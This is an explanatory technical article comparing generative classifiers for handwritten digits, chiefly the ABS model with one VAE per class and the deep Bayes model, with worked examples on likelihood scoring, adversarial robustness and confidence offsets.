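# Analysis by synthesis with variational autoencoders: classifying images with one generative model per class

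## Generative and discriminative classifiers

An image classifier gives a picture a label, such as "bus" or "the digit 7". Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples to directly compute $p(y|x)$, the probability of each possible label $y$ given the pixel values $x$. Such classifiers are called discriminative. A generative classifier instead learns what the images of each class look like, as a probability distribution $p(x|y)$ over images, and labels a new image by working out which class is most likely to have produced it. The best-known neural version is the Analysis by Synthesis model (ABS) from *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). It has a separately trained generative model for each of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

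Part of the motivation for using one generative model per class was an easily reproduced failure of discriminative networks. The researchers started with images of random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise a network's probability for the label "1" until it reached 90%. Both an ordinary convolutional network and the most robust MNIST network then available assigned this probability to images that no person would recognise as a digit.

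The last step of such a network (the softmax) exponentiates ten raw scores and divides each by the total, so the ten probabilities sum to one whatever the input, and there is no eleventh output for "not a digit". The network could assign 10% to each digit, which would be about right for noise, but training only rewards correct labels on real digits and does little to constrain the outputs for inputs far from those digits. The softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so a lead of 5 over each of the other nine gives a probability of 94%, whether the scores are 5 and 0 or −100 and −105.

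Before deep learning, Revow, Williams and Hinton (1996) had already warned in *Using generative models for handwritten digit recognition* that statistical recognisers occasionally give confident labels to images that look nothing like a character. They wrote that training the recogniser to reject junk helps somewhat, but that it is hard to collect a good sample of the rare kinds of junk.

### Bayes' rule with two classes

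A generative classifier gets from $p(x|y)$ to a label by Bayes' rule:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_c p(x|c)\,p(c)$$

Here $p(x|y)$ is the likelihood of the image $x$ under class $y$. The prior $p(y)$ is how common the class is, which one can estimate by counting labels in the training data. The denominator $p(x)$ is the sum of $p(x|y)\,p(y)$ over all classes.

Suppose there are only two classes, the digits 1 and 7, and they are equally common. The likelihoods below are invented and scaled so that a typical clean digit gets about 0.01 from the model of its own class.

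| Image | $p(x \mid 1)$ | $p(x \mid 7)$ | $p(x)$ | $p(1 \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 99% |
| A 1 with a long top stroke | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 56% |
| Noise | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-14}$ | $5 \times 10^{-13}$ | 99% |

The stroke that makes the middle image a plausible 7 also brings its probability of being a 7 close to 50%, as it should. The prior also matters, because if sevens were four times as common as ones, the same image would have a 76% probability of being a 7.

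The noise fits neither class, yet it gets the same 99% as the ordinary 1, because it fits class 7 even worse than class 1 and dividing by $p(x)$ keeps only the ratio between them. So Bayes' rule does not by itself fix the overconfidence of discriminative networks. But the generative classifier also computes the likelihood of the image under each class, which a discriminative network never does. Under class 1, the noise is ten billion times less likely than an ordinary 1, so the classifier can refuse to answer or lower its confidence.

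Real likelihoods are densities over hundreds of pixel values and can be extremely large or small. In practice, one therefore works with their logarithms and judges a value by comparing it with the values for genuine images of the class.

### Adversarial examples, distances and adversarial training

Discriminative networks can mistake noise that is far from any real digit for a 1, but they also fail on inputs very close to real images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err, although a person would still take it for a valid input. In the most famous case, a network correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, but after researchers added a faint pattern to the pixels, it labelled the photograph as a gibbon with high confidence.

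The perturbation is the difference between the original and the altered image, and an attack is a method for finding one. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient, the direction in pixel space in which the network's error grows fastest. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, but can probe the network with many inputs or build an adversarial example against a substitute network. Such examples often transfer, meaning that they also fool the target network. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and non-targeted if any wrong label will do.

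How large a perturbation is depends on the ruler. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to the pixels, each pixel having a brightness between 0 and 1. Three measures are in common use:

- $L_0$ distance: the number of pixels with $\delta_i \neq 0$.
- $L_2$ distance: the Euclidean length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ distance: the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

The $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances can rank the same changes to an image very differently. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.05 is a change of 784 in $L_0$, 1.4 in $L_2$ and 0.05 in $L_\infty$. Flipping twelve pixels from black to white is a change of 12 in $L_0$, about 3.5 in $L_2$ and 1 in $L_\infty$. Schott and colleagues allowed the attacker 12 pixels in $L_0$, 1.5 in $L_2$ or 0.3 in $L_\infty$. The faint overall shift is within their $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ limits but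 far outside their $L_0$ limit, while the twelve flipped pixels are within only the $L_0$ limit.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each image by up to a stated distance. The best figure for MNIST that Schott and colleagues could cite in 2018 was 88.79% at an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.3. Such figures are best read as upper bounds, because a weak attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Some defences only made the gradient useless to the attacker and left the adversarial examples in place, which researchers call gradient masking. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that several defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 were found to rely on gradient masking shortly after the acceptance decisions.

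Aleksander Madry and co-workers produced the network behind the 88.79% by adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples and including them in the training set so that the network learns to label them correctly. They found each example by taking repeated gradient steps from a random starting point, within a fixed $L_\infty$ distance of the original. Theirs was the only defence that had held up under independent scrutiny. However, this was the same robust network that classified noise as a 1, and Schott and colleagues found that perturbations in $L_0$ and $L_2$ fooled it about as easily as they fooled an undefended network. This evidence suggests that adversarial training made the network robust to the kind of perturbation it was trained on but taught it little about what a digit looks like.

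### Variational autoencoders and the ELBO

A generative classifier needs $p(x|y)$, which is hard to estimate because the 784 pixel values depend on one another in complicated ways. Schott and colleagues used variational autoencoders (VAEs) for this, a kind of neural generative model that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013.

A VAE assumes that each image comes from a short vector $z$, the latent code, which might capture things like slant and stroke thickness (nobody tells the model what the entries should mean). To produce an image, one draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution $p(z)$, and a network called the decoder turns it into a picture $G(z)$. The actual pixels then scatter around $G(z)$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so

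$$\log p_\theta(x|z) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert x - G(z) \rVert_2^2 + \text{const},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the decoder's parameters. An image is likely under a code if the decoder's picture for that code is close to it, pixel by pixel.

The likelihood of the image itself is an average over all codes, $p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$. This integral has no usable closed form, and sampling codes at random is a poor way to estimate it because nearly all of them decode to something unlike $x$. The VAE therefore has another network, the encoder, which takes the image and returns a normal distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ over the codes that plausibly produced it. Multiplying and dividing by $q_\phi$ inside the integral gives a bound in a few lines:

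$$\begin{aligned}
\log p_\theta(x) &= \log \int q_\phi(z|x)\,\frac{p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)}{q_\phi(z|x)}\,dz \\
&= \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z|x)}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)}{q_\phi(z|x)}\right] \\
&\geq \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z|x)}\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)}{q_\phi(z|x)}\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big[q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]
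\end{aligned}$$

The inequality is Jensen's. It holds because the logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The final expression is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its expectation term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image from the encoder's codes. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it penalizes codes that would be unusual under $p(z)$. Training adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO on the training images.

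How much does the bound give away? Exactly $D_{KL}[q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)]$, the distance between the encoder's guess and the true distribution of codes for that image. (Schott and colleagues describe the divergence inside the ELBO in these words. That is a slip: the term inside the bound compares the encoder's output with the prior.)

The ELBO of a VAE trained only on images of sevens is a lower bound on $\log p(x|7)$. Training one VAE per digit gives ten such bounds to compare, but the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood can differ from class to class. Suppose an image of a 7 has a true log-likelihood 5 units higher under the model of sevens than under the model of ones. If the bound is 10 units too low for sevens and only 3 units too low for ones, the image is classified as a 1.

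### From speech spectra to one model per digit

The phrase "analysis by synthesis" comes from speech research. Bell, Fujisaki and colleagues (1961), in *Reduction of Speech Spectra by Analysis-by-Synthesis Techniques*, used it for a method of measuring vowels and consonants, and referred to work by Donald MacKay in 1951 and by Morris Halle and Kenneth Stevens in 1959. Their computer started from a guess at the resonances of the speaker's vocal tract, generated the sound spectrum those resonances would produce, and compared it with the recorded one. It repeated this with new guesses, chosen by the experimenter in one version and by a program in another, until the error was as small as possible. The resonances with the smallest error were the analysis. Halle and Stevens (1962), in *Speech recognition*, proposed a recogniser that would use the same approach to turn speech into a sequence of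 phonemes.

Bell and colleagues already considered it a central problem to find a search strategy that reaches the best match with few trial spectra.

Vision researchers took up analysis by synthesis as a form of Bayesian inference, with Hermann von Helmholtz's view of perception as a precedent. Yuille and Kersten's 2006 article *Vision as Bayesian inference* describes a system in which fast discriminative detectors propose what might be in a picture and generative models test the proposals against the pixels. In one example, the detectors mistake tree bark for a face, and the system rejects the proposal because a generative model of something else explains those pixels better. The detectors shorten the search, since trying every possible explanation of a natural image is infeasible.

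Handwritten digits are a much easier case, because there are only ten classes and a program can try them all. *Adaptive Elastic Models for Hand-Printed Character Recognition* (Hinton, Williams and Revow, 1991) models a digit as a flexible curve (a spline) whose shape depends on about eight control points, with small Gaussian sources of ink along its length. To classify an image, the program bends and shifts each digit's curve to fit the ink as well as possible. It penalizes each model for the ink it fails to account for and for how far the curve had to bend from its usual shape, then picks the digit with the lowest total penalty. This is the same trade-off as in the ELBO, between matching the image and keeping the code typical, except that people designed the decoder by hand.

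The early test involved only distinguishing twos from threes, with 10 errors in 608 images. Hinton and colleagues also had a rule for rejecting an image when even the best-fitting curve was badly deformed, but no test image triggered it, so the experiment didn't show whether the rule could reject junk images.

The 1996 system of Revow and colleagues covered all ten digits. It mislabelled 1.5% of a test set of 2,213 cleanly segmented digits, and 3.1% of a larger set that included badly segmented ones. On the larger set, the best single algorithm in a published comparison had an error rate of about 3.0%. The system's accuracy was therefore competitive, but it classified only five or six images a minute, roughly a hundred times slower than practical classifiers. Fitting a single digit model took about 1.1 seconds on a workstation of the time.

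The system was also partly discriminative. The natural score was the total penalty for the fit, but accuracy improved when the program added five more measurements of each fit and weighted them with a small network that the team trained to predict the labels. One of the five corrected a flaw in the penalty, which counted ink that the curve missed but hardly increased when the curve ran through blank paper. The model of a 4 could therefore fit an image of a 7 quite well even if its crossbar lay where there was no ink. A generative classifier can score only what its model of the image covers. The VAE's Gaussian pixel model avoids at least this flaw because it scores every pixel, including blank ones.

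### Bus features, and why not just clean the image

The intuition behind ABS, as Schott and colleagues put it, is that "an image of a bus should contain actual bus features". A discriminative network can rely on any pattern that separates buses from the other classes in its training data, even one that has little to do with buses. A model of $p(x|\text{bus})$ has to account for the entire image, so in theory a few stray pixels that favour "bus" should count for little if the rest of the image lacks the features of a bus. Whether a VAE's likelihood tracks features in this way is an empirical question, because the ELBO has no explicit term for features such as wheels or windows and mostly measures pixel-by-pixel differences between an image and its reconstruction.

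Some defences before ABS also used generative models against adversarial examples. Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, for example, trained one generative model on images of all classes together. Given a suspicious input, they looked for a nearby image that was natural according to the model and passed this cleaned version to an ordinary discriminative classifier. MagNet worked similarly and could also reject inputs too far from the natural images.

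None of these defenses proved effective against later attacks. Schott and colleagues think this is because many adversarial examples already look like normal images, so cleaning has little to remove, and because the final classifier is as vulnerable as before. An attacker only needs to find an input whose cleaned version still fools the classifier, and with any natural amount of variation in the data, such an input almost always exists.

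Modelling each class separately removes that last stage, because the likelihoods determine the label. To get a 7 classified as a 1, an attacker has to make the image more probable under the model of 1s than under the model of 7s, which should mean making it look like a 1 if both models are good. The system can still be attacked, because a VAE's encoder is a neural network, vulnerable to the same small perturbations as any other. An attacker who can disrupt the encoding can corrupt the score without visibly changing the image.

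## Scoring an image under each class

ABS avoids this weakness by using the encoder only during training. To score a new image under a class, it searches for the latent code whose decoded picture best matches the image. The digit recognisers of the 1990s did something similar when they bent a curve until it fitted the ink.

### Training one VAE per digit

Schott and colleagues trained each VAE on about 6,000 images of its own digit. The VAE for sevens never trains on a 1, and nothing in its training rewards telling the two digits apart, so any ability to classify has to come from comparing the trained models.

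The ten VAEs have the same architecture but separate weights. The encoder has four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and outputs 16 numbers: a mean and a width for each of the eight entries of the latent code. The decoder also has four layers and turns eight numbers into a 28 × 28 picture. Its last layer limits every output to between 0 and 1, the range of pixel brightness.

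The code can be as short as eight numbers because it only has to describe how someone wrote the digit; the choice of VAE already determines which digit it is. Schott and colleagues tuned the code's length to reach 99% accuracy on the test images, so their reported accuracy on clean images is probably slightly too high.

The training objective was the ELBO with an adjustable weight $\beta$ on the divergence term. The weight started at 10 and fell to 1 over 50 epochs (passes through the training data). A high $\beta$ heavily penalizes unusual codes, so at first the encoder's output stays close to the standard normal distribution $p(z)$. As $\beta$ falls, the codes can carry more detail about each image, and at $\beta = 1$ the objective is the ordinary ELBO. This schedule plausibly helps at test time too, because the search starts from codes drawn at random from $p(z)$, which need to decode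 to proper digits.

### The latent search and the class score

For a new image $x$, ABS repeats the following procedure for each of the ten classes:

1. Draw 8,000 random codes from $p(z)$, decode each one with the decoder of that class, and compute its score.
2. Take the code with the best score and improve it with 50 gradient steps. Each step adjusts the eight numbers in the code to raise the score, while the weights of the decoder stay fixed.
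3. Keep the best score as the class score.

(The first version of the paper had 10,000 codes and 20 steps.)

The search begins with random codes because gradient steps only climb to the nearest peak. A poor starting code might decode to a 7 that slants the wrong way, and every small change to the code might make the match worse even though a much better one exists elsewhere. A grid with three values in each of the eight dimensions would have $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points, so 8,000 random codes are about as coarse, but this is apparently enough to find a good starting point for most digits.

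The score that the search maximises has a term for the reconstruction error and a penalty for unusual codes:

$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z \left\{ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert x - G_y(z)\rVert_2^2 \;-\; D_{KL}\big[\mathcal{N}(z, \sigma_q^2 I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big] \right\} + C$$

Here $G_y$ is the decoder for class $y$ and $C$ is a constant. The pixel noise width $\sigma$ measures how far real pixels typically scatter around the decoder's picture. The posterior width $\sigma_q$ measures how far the plausible codes for an image spread around the best one, and ABS fixes it at test time instead of taking it from the encoder. Schott and colleagues write $\sigma$ for both in some of their formulas and use $\sigma_q$ only in parts of the appendix, which is confusing because the two widths are unrelated quantities, the first in units of brightness and the second in units of the latent code.

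They also have very different effects on the result. For normal distributions, the divergence has a closed form:

$$D_{KL}\big[\mathcal{N}(z, \sigma_q^2 I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big] = \frac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert_2^2 + \frac{L}{2}\left(\sigma_q^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_q^2\right)$$

where $L = 8$ is the length of the code. Only $\frac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert_2^2$ depends on the code. The rest is the same number for every image and every class, so $\sigma_q$ drops out of the comparison between classes (unless one multiplies the scores by class weights, as Binary ABS does). By contrast, $\sigma$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If $\sigma$ is small, a close match to the pixels is worth almost any code, however strange.

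The class score differs from the ELBO only in that it evaluates the reconstruction term at a single code instead of averaging it over the encoder's distribution over codes. Up to a constant, $\ell_y(x)$ is therefore the logarithm of $p(x|z)\,p(z)$ at the most probable code. Unlike the ELBO, it is not guaranteed to stay below the log-likelihood, although Schott and colleagues call it a lower bound.

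The single code also doesn't show how many other codes would explain the image nearly as well. Suppose two classes have the same ABS score, but the region of good codes for one class is half as wide in each of the eight dimensions. The true log-likelihood under that class is then lower by roughly $8 \ln 2 \approx 5.5$.

### A four-pixel example

In a simplified image of two by two pixels, a 7 is bright everywhere except the bottom left, and a 1 is bright only on the right. The image to be scored has brightness 0.6 at the top left, 1 in both right pixels and 0 at the bottom left. It could be a 7 with a faint top stroke or a 1 with a heavy serif.

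In this example with invented numbers, the latent code is a single number $z$ that controls the top-left pixel, and both decoders get the other three pixels exactly right. The decoder for sevens gives the top-left pixel a brightness of $0.8 + 0.1z$, and the decoder for ones gives it $0.1 + 0.1z$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the factor $1/(2\sigma^2)$ is 50. The scores leave out the constants that both classes share.

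| Class | Code $z$ | Top-left pixel | Error term | Code penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 7 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **−1** |
| 7 | −2 | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 0 | −12.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 3.125 | 3.125 | **−6.25** |
| 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 12.5 | −12.5 |

The search finds $z = -1$ for the sevens and $z = 2.5$ for the ones, and the image is labeled 7 by a margin of 5.25. Neither code reproduces the image perfectly, because the penalty for moving further from zero would outweigh the improvement in the match.

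Both decoders can reproduce the image exactly, so reconstruction error alone would give a tie. The penalty favours the 7 because the decoder for 1s would need a code five standard deviations from the centre, while the decoder for 7s needs one only two away. Schott and colleagues mention an earlier classifier, from 2017, that also had one generator per class but relied only on reconstruction error.

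Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.2 changes the best scores to −0.4 and −2.5 and shrinks the margin from 5.25 to 2.1. The label stays the same, but the smaller margin is weaker evidence for it.

### Why the encoder is a weak point

An encoder could supply a code for each class in a single pass, with no search. In the example, a good encoder for sevens would return a code near −1. But if a small change to the pixels shifted that code to −4, the score for 7 would fall to −10, below the −6.25 for 1, and the label would flip. The decoder for sevens could still explain the image well, but the encoder would have supplied the wrong code.

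Two groups had shown before ABS that one can manipulate VAE encoders in this way. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to alter an image so that the autoencoder would reconstruct a completely different one. Aiming at the output directly only blurred the reconstruction, so they aimed at the latent code instead. For an original image $x$ and a target image $x_t$, they looked for a distortion $d$ that solves

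$$\min_d \;\Delta\big(q_\phi(z|x+d),\, q_\phi(z|x_t)\big) + \lambda \lVert d \rVert,$$

where $\Delta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's outputs for the two images, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise large distortions. They ran the attack on 25 random pairs of images, with 100 values of $\lambda$ for each, on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

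*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a situation in which such an attack would matter. Two people save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of images. An attacker gives the sender a slightly altered picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the code into something else, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's account. Kos and colleagues tested three ways of altering the picture. One matched the latent code to that of a target image, one matched the reconstruction, and one fooled a classifier trained on the latent codes. They found matching the reconstruction very successful, although what seems to be the same approach had failed for Tabacof and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that matching the latent code worked best of the three.

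Tabacof and colleagues found autoencoders much harder to fool than ordinary classifiers. Distortions of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged, and moving a reconstruction closer to the target image took a roughly proportional increase in distortion. Autoencoders trained on MNIST were also much more resistant than those trained on SVHN. Wiyatno and colleagues nevertheless take attacks on autoencoders as a warning against naively favouring generative models as a defence.

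A VAE-based classifier is easier to attack than the autoencoders in these experiments in two respects. The attackers in the experiments tried to make the decoder produce a particular wrong image, whereas fooling the classifier only takes a code bad enough for the true class to lose to the runner-up. The classifier also makes an abrupt decision when it compares its ten VAE scores. When Tabacof and colleagues attacked ordinary classifiers, the raw scores also changed in proportion to the distortion, and only the probabilities computed from those scores jumped suddenly. Some of the resistance they measured in autoencoders would therefore probably disappear in a VAE-based classifier.

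With latent search, an attacker can't simply push the code to a poor value, because the 8,000 random codes don't depend on the image and the gradient steps run through the decoder. For any one code, a small change to the image can only change the squared error by a limited amount, which makes it possible to derive robustness guarantees for ABS. However, the guarantee only holds if the search finds the best code. Schott and colleagues rightly put "exact" in quotation marks when they describe their inference, since 50 gradient steps from one starting point may end at a local maximum below the best one.

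### What the search costs

Trying 8,000 random codes for each of the ten classes takes 80,000 decoder evaluations per image. The refinement adds 10 × 50 = 500 gradient steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through a decoder. A discriminative network labels the same image with a single forward pass. Classifying the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set takes 800 million decoder evaluations and 5 million gradient steps.

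If the classifier uses the same random codes for every image, it can decode them once and store the 80,000 pictures, about 63 million numbers at 784 pixels each. For each new image, it then only has to compare the image with the stored pictures and run the gradient steps, which depend on the image.

The computation also grows in proportion to the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and the same settings, one image would require 8 million decoder evaluations and 50,000 gradient steps. The decoders would also have to be much larger to produce natural images. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that using one VAE per class does not scale efficiently.

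Researchers who use 3D object models have the same difficulty. Their "render-and-compare" systems estimate an object's pose by adjusting it until the rendered features match those of the image. *Robust 3D-aware Object Classification via Discriminative Render-and-Compare* (2023) notes that classifying with these systems takes a lot of computation because the pose search has to run for every candidate class. It adds that they classify poorly because each class has its own feature extractor and nothing trains the features to discriminate between classes. The VAEs in ABS are also trained separately, but they compare raw pixels, so all ten classes are at least scored by the same measure.

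### One model for all classes

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) introduced deep Bayes at about the same time as ABS. Deep Bayes needs much less computation than ABS. It uses one model for all classes, with the label as an additional input, and keeps the encoder at test time.

The encoder $q(z|x,y)$ takes an image together with a candidate label. Given a picture of a 7 and the label "1", it proposes codes that could have produced this picture if it were a 1. In the MNIST version, three convolutional layers process the image, and the label then enters as ten extra numbers, nine of them 0 and one of them 1. The latent code has 64 entries instead of eight. Training maximises a bound of the same kind as the ELBO, but for the image and its label together:

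$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x,y)}\left[\log \frac{p(x, z, y)}{q(z|x, y)}\right] \leq \log p(x, y)$$

To score a test image under a class, the classifier draws $K$ codes $z_1, \dots, z_K$ from the encoder's distribution for that class and computes

$$\log p(x, y) \approx \log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x, z_k, y)}{q(z_k|x, y)}.$$

This is importance sampling. Dividing by $q(z_k|x,y)$ corrects for drawing the codes from the encoder instead of the prior. Li and colleagues used $K = 10$ codes. The score is for $p(x,y)$ rather than $p(x|y)$, so it already accounts for how common the class is.

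The importance-sampling formula takes the logarithm after averaging, while the ELBO averages the logarithms, so the two can differ considerably when some codes fit badly. Suppose three codes have log-ratios of −100, −103 and −110. Their average is about −104.3, but the importance-sampling formula gives about −101.0, because the best code dominates the sum. The average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood, so by Jensen's inequality the score tends to be somewhat too low. The error shrinks as $K$ grows.

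### Four ways to connect label, code and image

Li and colleagues built four generative versions of the model, which differ in how a labelled image is generated. Two of them pick the label first and then draw a code $z$ from a distribution that belongs to that label. The other two draw the code first, and a small network predicts the label from it. Within each pair, one decoder receives both the label and the code, and the other receives only the code. When the decoder receives only the code, everything that distinguishes a picture of a 1 from a picture of a 7 has to pass through $z$, which Li and colleagues call a bottleneck.

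| Drawn first | Decoder receives | Name | $p(x,z,y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code and label | GFZ | $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z,y)$ |
| Label | Code and label | GFY | $p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z,y)$ |
| Code | Code only | GBZ | $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z)$ |
| Label | Code only | GBY | $p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z)$ |

In the names, G stands for generative, F for fully connected and B for bottleneck. The last letter gives the variable that comes first.

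Li and colleagues point out that ABS corresponds to GFY, since in each model the label comes first and the image depends on both label and code. But ABS uses the same standard normal distribution of codes for every class, while GFY learns a separate distribution for each label. ABS also has a separate decoder for each class, while GFY uses one decoder for all labels.

The bottleneck changes where the classification happens. Once the code is known, the image provides no further information about the label, so

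$$p(y|x) = \int p(y|z)\,p(z|x)\,dz.$$

In GBY, each label has its own normal distribution over codes, and an image's label depends on which distribution its code fits best. In GBZ, a small neural network predicts the label from the code. This resembles the design that Schott and colleagues criticised in earlier defences, where a discriminative classifier sits behind a generative model. Kos and colleagues found that the classifier they had attached to a VAE's codes made confident mistakes on codes far from the training data. GBZ differs in that all its parts train together, and a code gets a high score only if it also explains the pixels. It was the most robust of the four versions against several of Li and colleagues' attacks.

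On clean images, GBZ was slightly less accurate than the others. Li and colleagues write that all their MNIST classifiers exceeded 98%, but in their appendix they report 96.6% to 97.5% for GBZ, depending on the length of the code, and about 98.8% for GBY. On a harder task, telling aeroplanes from frogs in small photographs, GFZ reached 91.6%, GFY 91.2%, GBY 90.7% and GBZ 89.4%. Giving the decoder the label may help a little, but the differences are small and each accuracy is a single figure without error bars.

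### What each design gains and gives up

With ten classes and ten codes per class, deep Bayes needs no gradient steps and 100 decoder evaluations per image, 800 times fewer than ABS. The convolutional part of the encoder does not depend on the label, so it runs once per image, and only the smaller layers after it run once per class. With 1,000 classes, deep Bayes would need 10,000 decoder evaluations per image. That is still a lot more work than one forward pass, but ABS would need 8 million evaluations.

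The encoder also makes longer codes practical. Random search works in ABS because the code has only eight entries. Deep Bayes uses 64, and a grid with three values for each entry would have about $10^{30}$ points, so 8,000 random codes would cover almost none of it. Images more complicated than digits probably need longer codes, so the search in ABS would be less reliable for them, and each decoder evaluation would take more computation.

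A drawback of deep Bayes is that it depends on the encoder when it classifies. If an attacker misdirects the encoder for the true class, all ten codes are likely to be poor, and averaging over them doesn't help much. Li and colleagues cite the attacks on VAE encoders and do not claim that their models would withstand every attack. Drawing the codes at random offers limited protection because an attacker can take the sampling into account. When Li and colleagues did this, their attacks on GBZ and GBY became more effective.

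The shared decoder in deep Bayes can reuse what it learns about strokes in one digit when it generates another, whereas each VAE in ABS has to learn about strokes from scratch, using a tenth of the data. However, adding an eleventh class to ABS only requires training one more VAE, and the scores under the existing ten classes don't change. In deep Bayes, a new label changes the inputs of the shared networks, so adding a class requires retraining the model, which may change any of the old scores.

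## Choosing a label or rejecting the input

A label is doubtful if the image fits several classes about equally well or fits none of them. Bayes' rule and the ordinary softmax show only the first problem, because they divide each class's score by the total, which removes the information about how small the total is.

ABS and deep Bayes can also show when an input fits no class well, because they compute a score for each class before normalizing the scores into probabilities. ABS lowers its confidence when every score is low. Deep Bayes doesn't adjust the probabilities and uses separate rules for rejecting inputs.

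### A softmax with an offset

ABS turns the ten class scores $\ell_y(x)$ into probabilities as follows:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\right)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, this is the ordinary softmax.

Without the scale $\alpha$, almost every confidence would be close to 100%, because log-likelihoods add up over 784 pixels and even a modest difference in fit produces a large gap between the scores. In the four-pixel example, the score for the 7 was higher by 5.25. With two classes and no offset, that gives a confidence of 99.5% at $\alpha = 1$ and 63% at $\alpha = 0.1$. Schott and colleagues fit $\alpha$ by minimising the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which heavily penalises a low probability for the correct label.

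The offset $\eta$ is a small positive constant. Suppose one class dominates, with an exponentiated score of $s = e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)}$, and the other nine are close to zero. The confidence is then

$$\frac{s + \eta}{s + 10\eta},$$

which is 81/90 = 0.9 if $s = 80\eta$ and 2/11 ≈ 0.18 if $s = \eta$. As $s$ approaches zero, the confidence falls to 0.1, the same as for every other digit. The table compares this with the ordinary softmax for four invented images.

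| Image | Exponentiated scores | Ordinary softmax | With offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | $80\eta$ for 7, others near 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Halfway between 1 and 7 | $80\eta$ for both, others near 0 | 50% | 48% |
| A poor match, closest to 7 | $\eta$ for 7, others near 0 | 100% | 18% |
| Noise, closest to 7 | $0.001\eta$ for 7, others far lower | 100% | 10% |

Another way to read the formula is that it adds an eleventh option, "none of the above", and then divides that option's probability equally among the ten digits. Writing $S$ for the sum of the ten exponentiated scores,

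$$p(y|x) = w\,\frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)}}{S} + (1 - w)\,\frac{1}{10}, \qquad w = \frac{S}{S + 10\eta}.$$

The weight $w$ is close to 1 when at least one class explains the image well and close to 0 when none does. The final confidence can be low because no class fits well or because several fit about equally well, and it doesn't show which. An image with a lone score of $8\eta$ gets a confidence of 50%, about the same as the image halfway between 1 and 7. But $w$ is 44% for the poor match and 94% for the ambiguous digit, so it can be used to find the reason for the low confidence.

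Schott and colleagues chose $\eta$ so that the median confidence on clean test images was 0.9. Half of these images therefore have a confidence of 0.9 or less, and the average can't exceed 0.95, although ABS labels 99% of them correctly. These confidences are too low to be accurate probabilities for ordinary digits and are more useful for ranking images from convincing to doubtful.

The offset never changes the winning label, because it adds the same amount to every class. In Binary ABS, the variant that rounds each pixel to black or white, Schott and colleagues multiplied each class score by a weight between 0.96 and 1.06, which they trained on the labels. These weights can change the winning label, because a few percent of a large log-likelihood can be enough to reverse a close decision. They may partly correct for scores that are systematically too low for some digits, but they also make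 Binary ABS slightly discriminative.

### Pushing noise towards a label

Schott and colleagues also ran ABS through the test in which two discriminative networks had labelled optimised noise as a 1 with 90% confidence. They report that ABS made no confident predictions for images far from the training data.

This is what we would expect from the formula. To reach 90%, an image needs an exponentiated score of at least $80\eta$ for the target digit, which means fitting about as well as a typical clean test image. The only way to reach that score is to make the image resemble something that digit's decoder can produce.

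However, the experiment is fairly weak evidence. Schott and colleagues show images optimised towards the label "1" but give no success rate over many attempts. When discussing their other attacks, they also acknowledge that the structure of ABS prevents an attacker from computing gradients through it, so the search for confident noise may have been less effective against ABS than against the networks.

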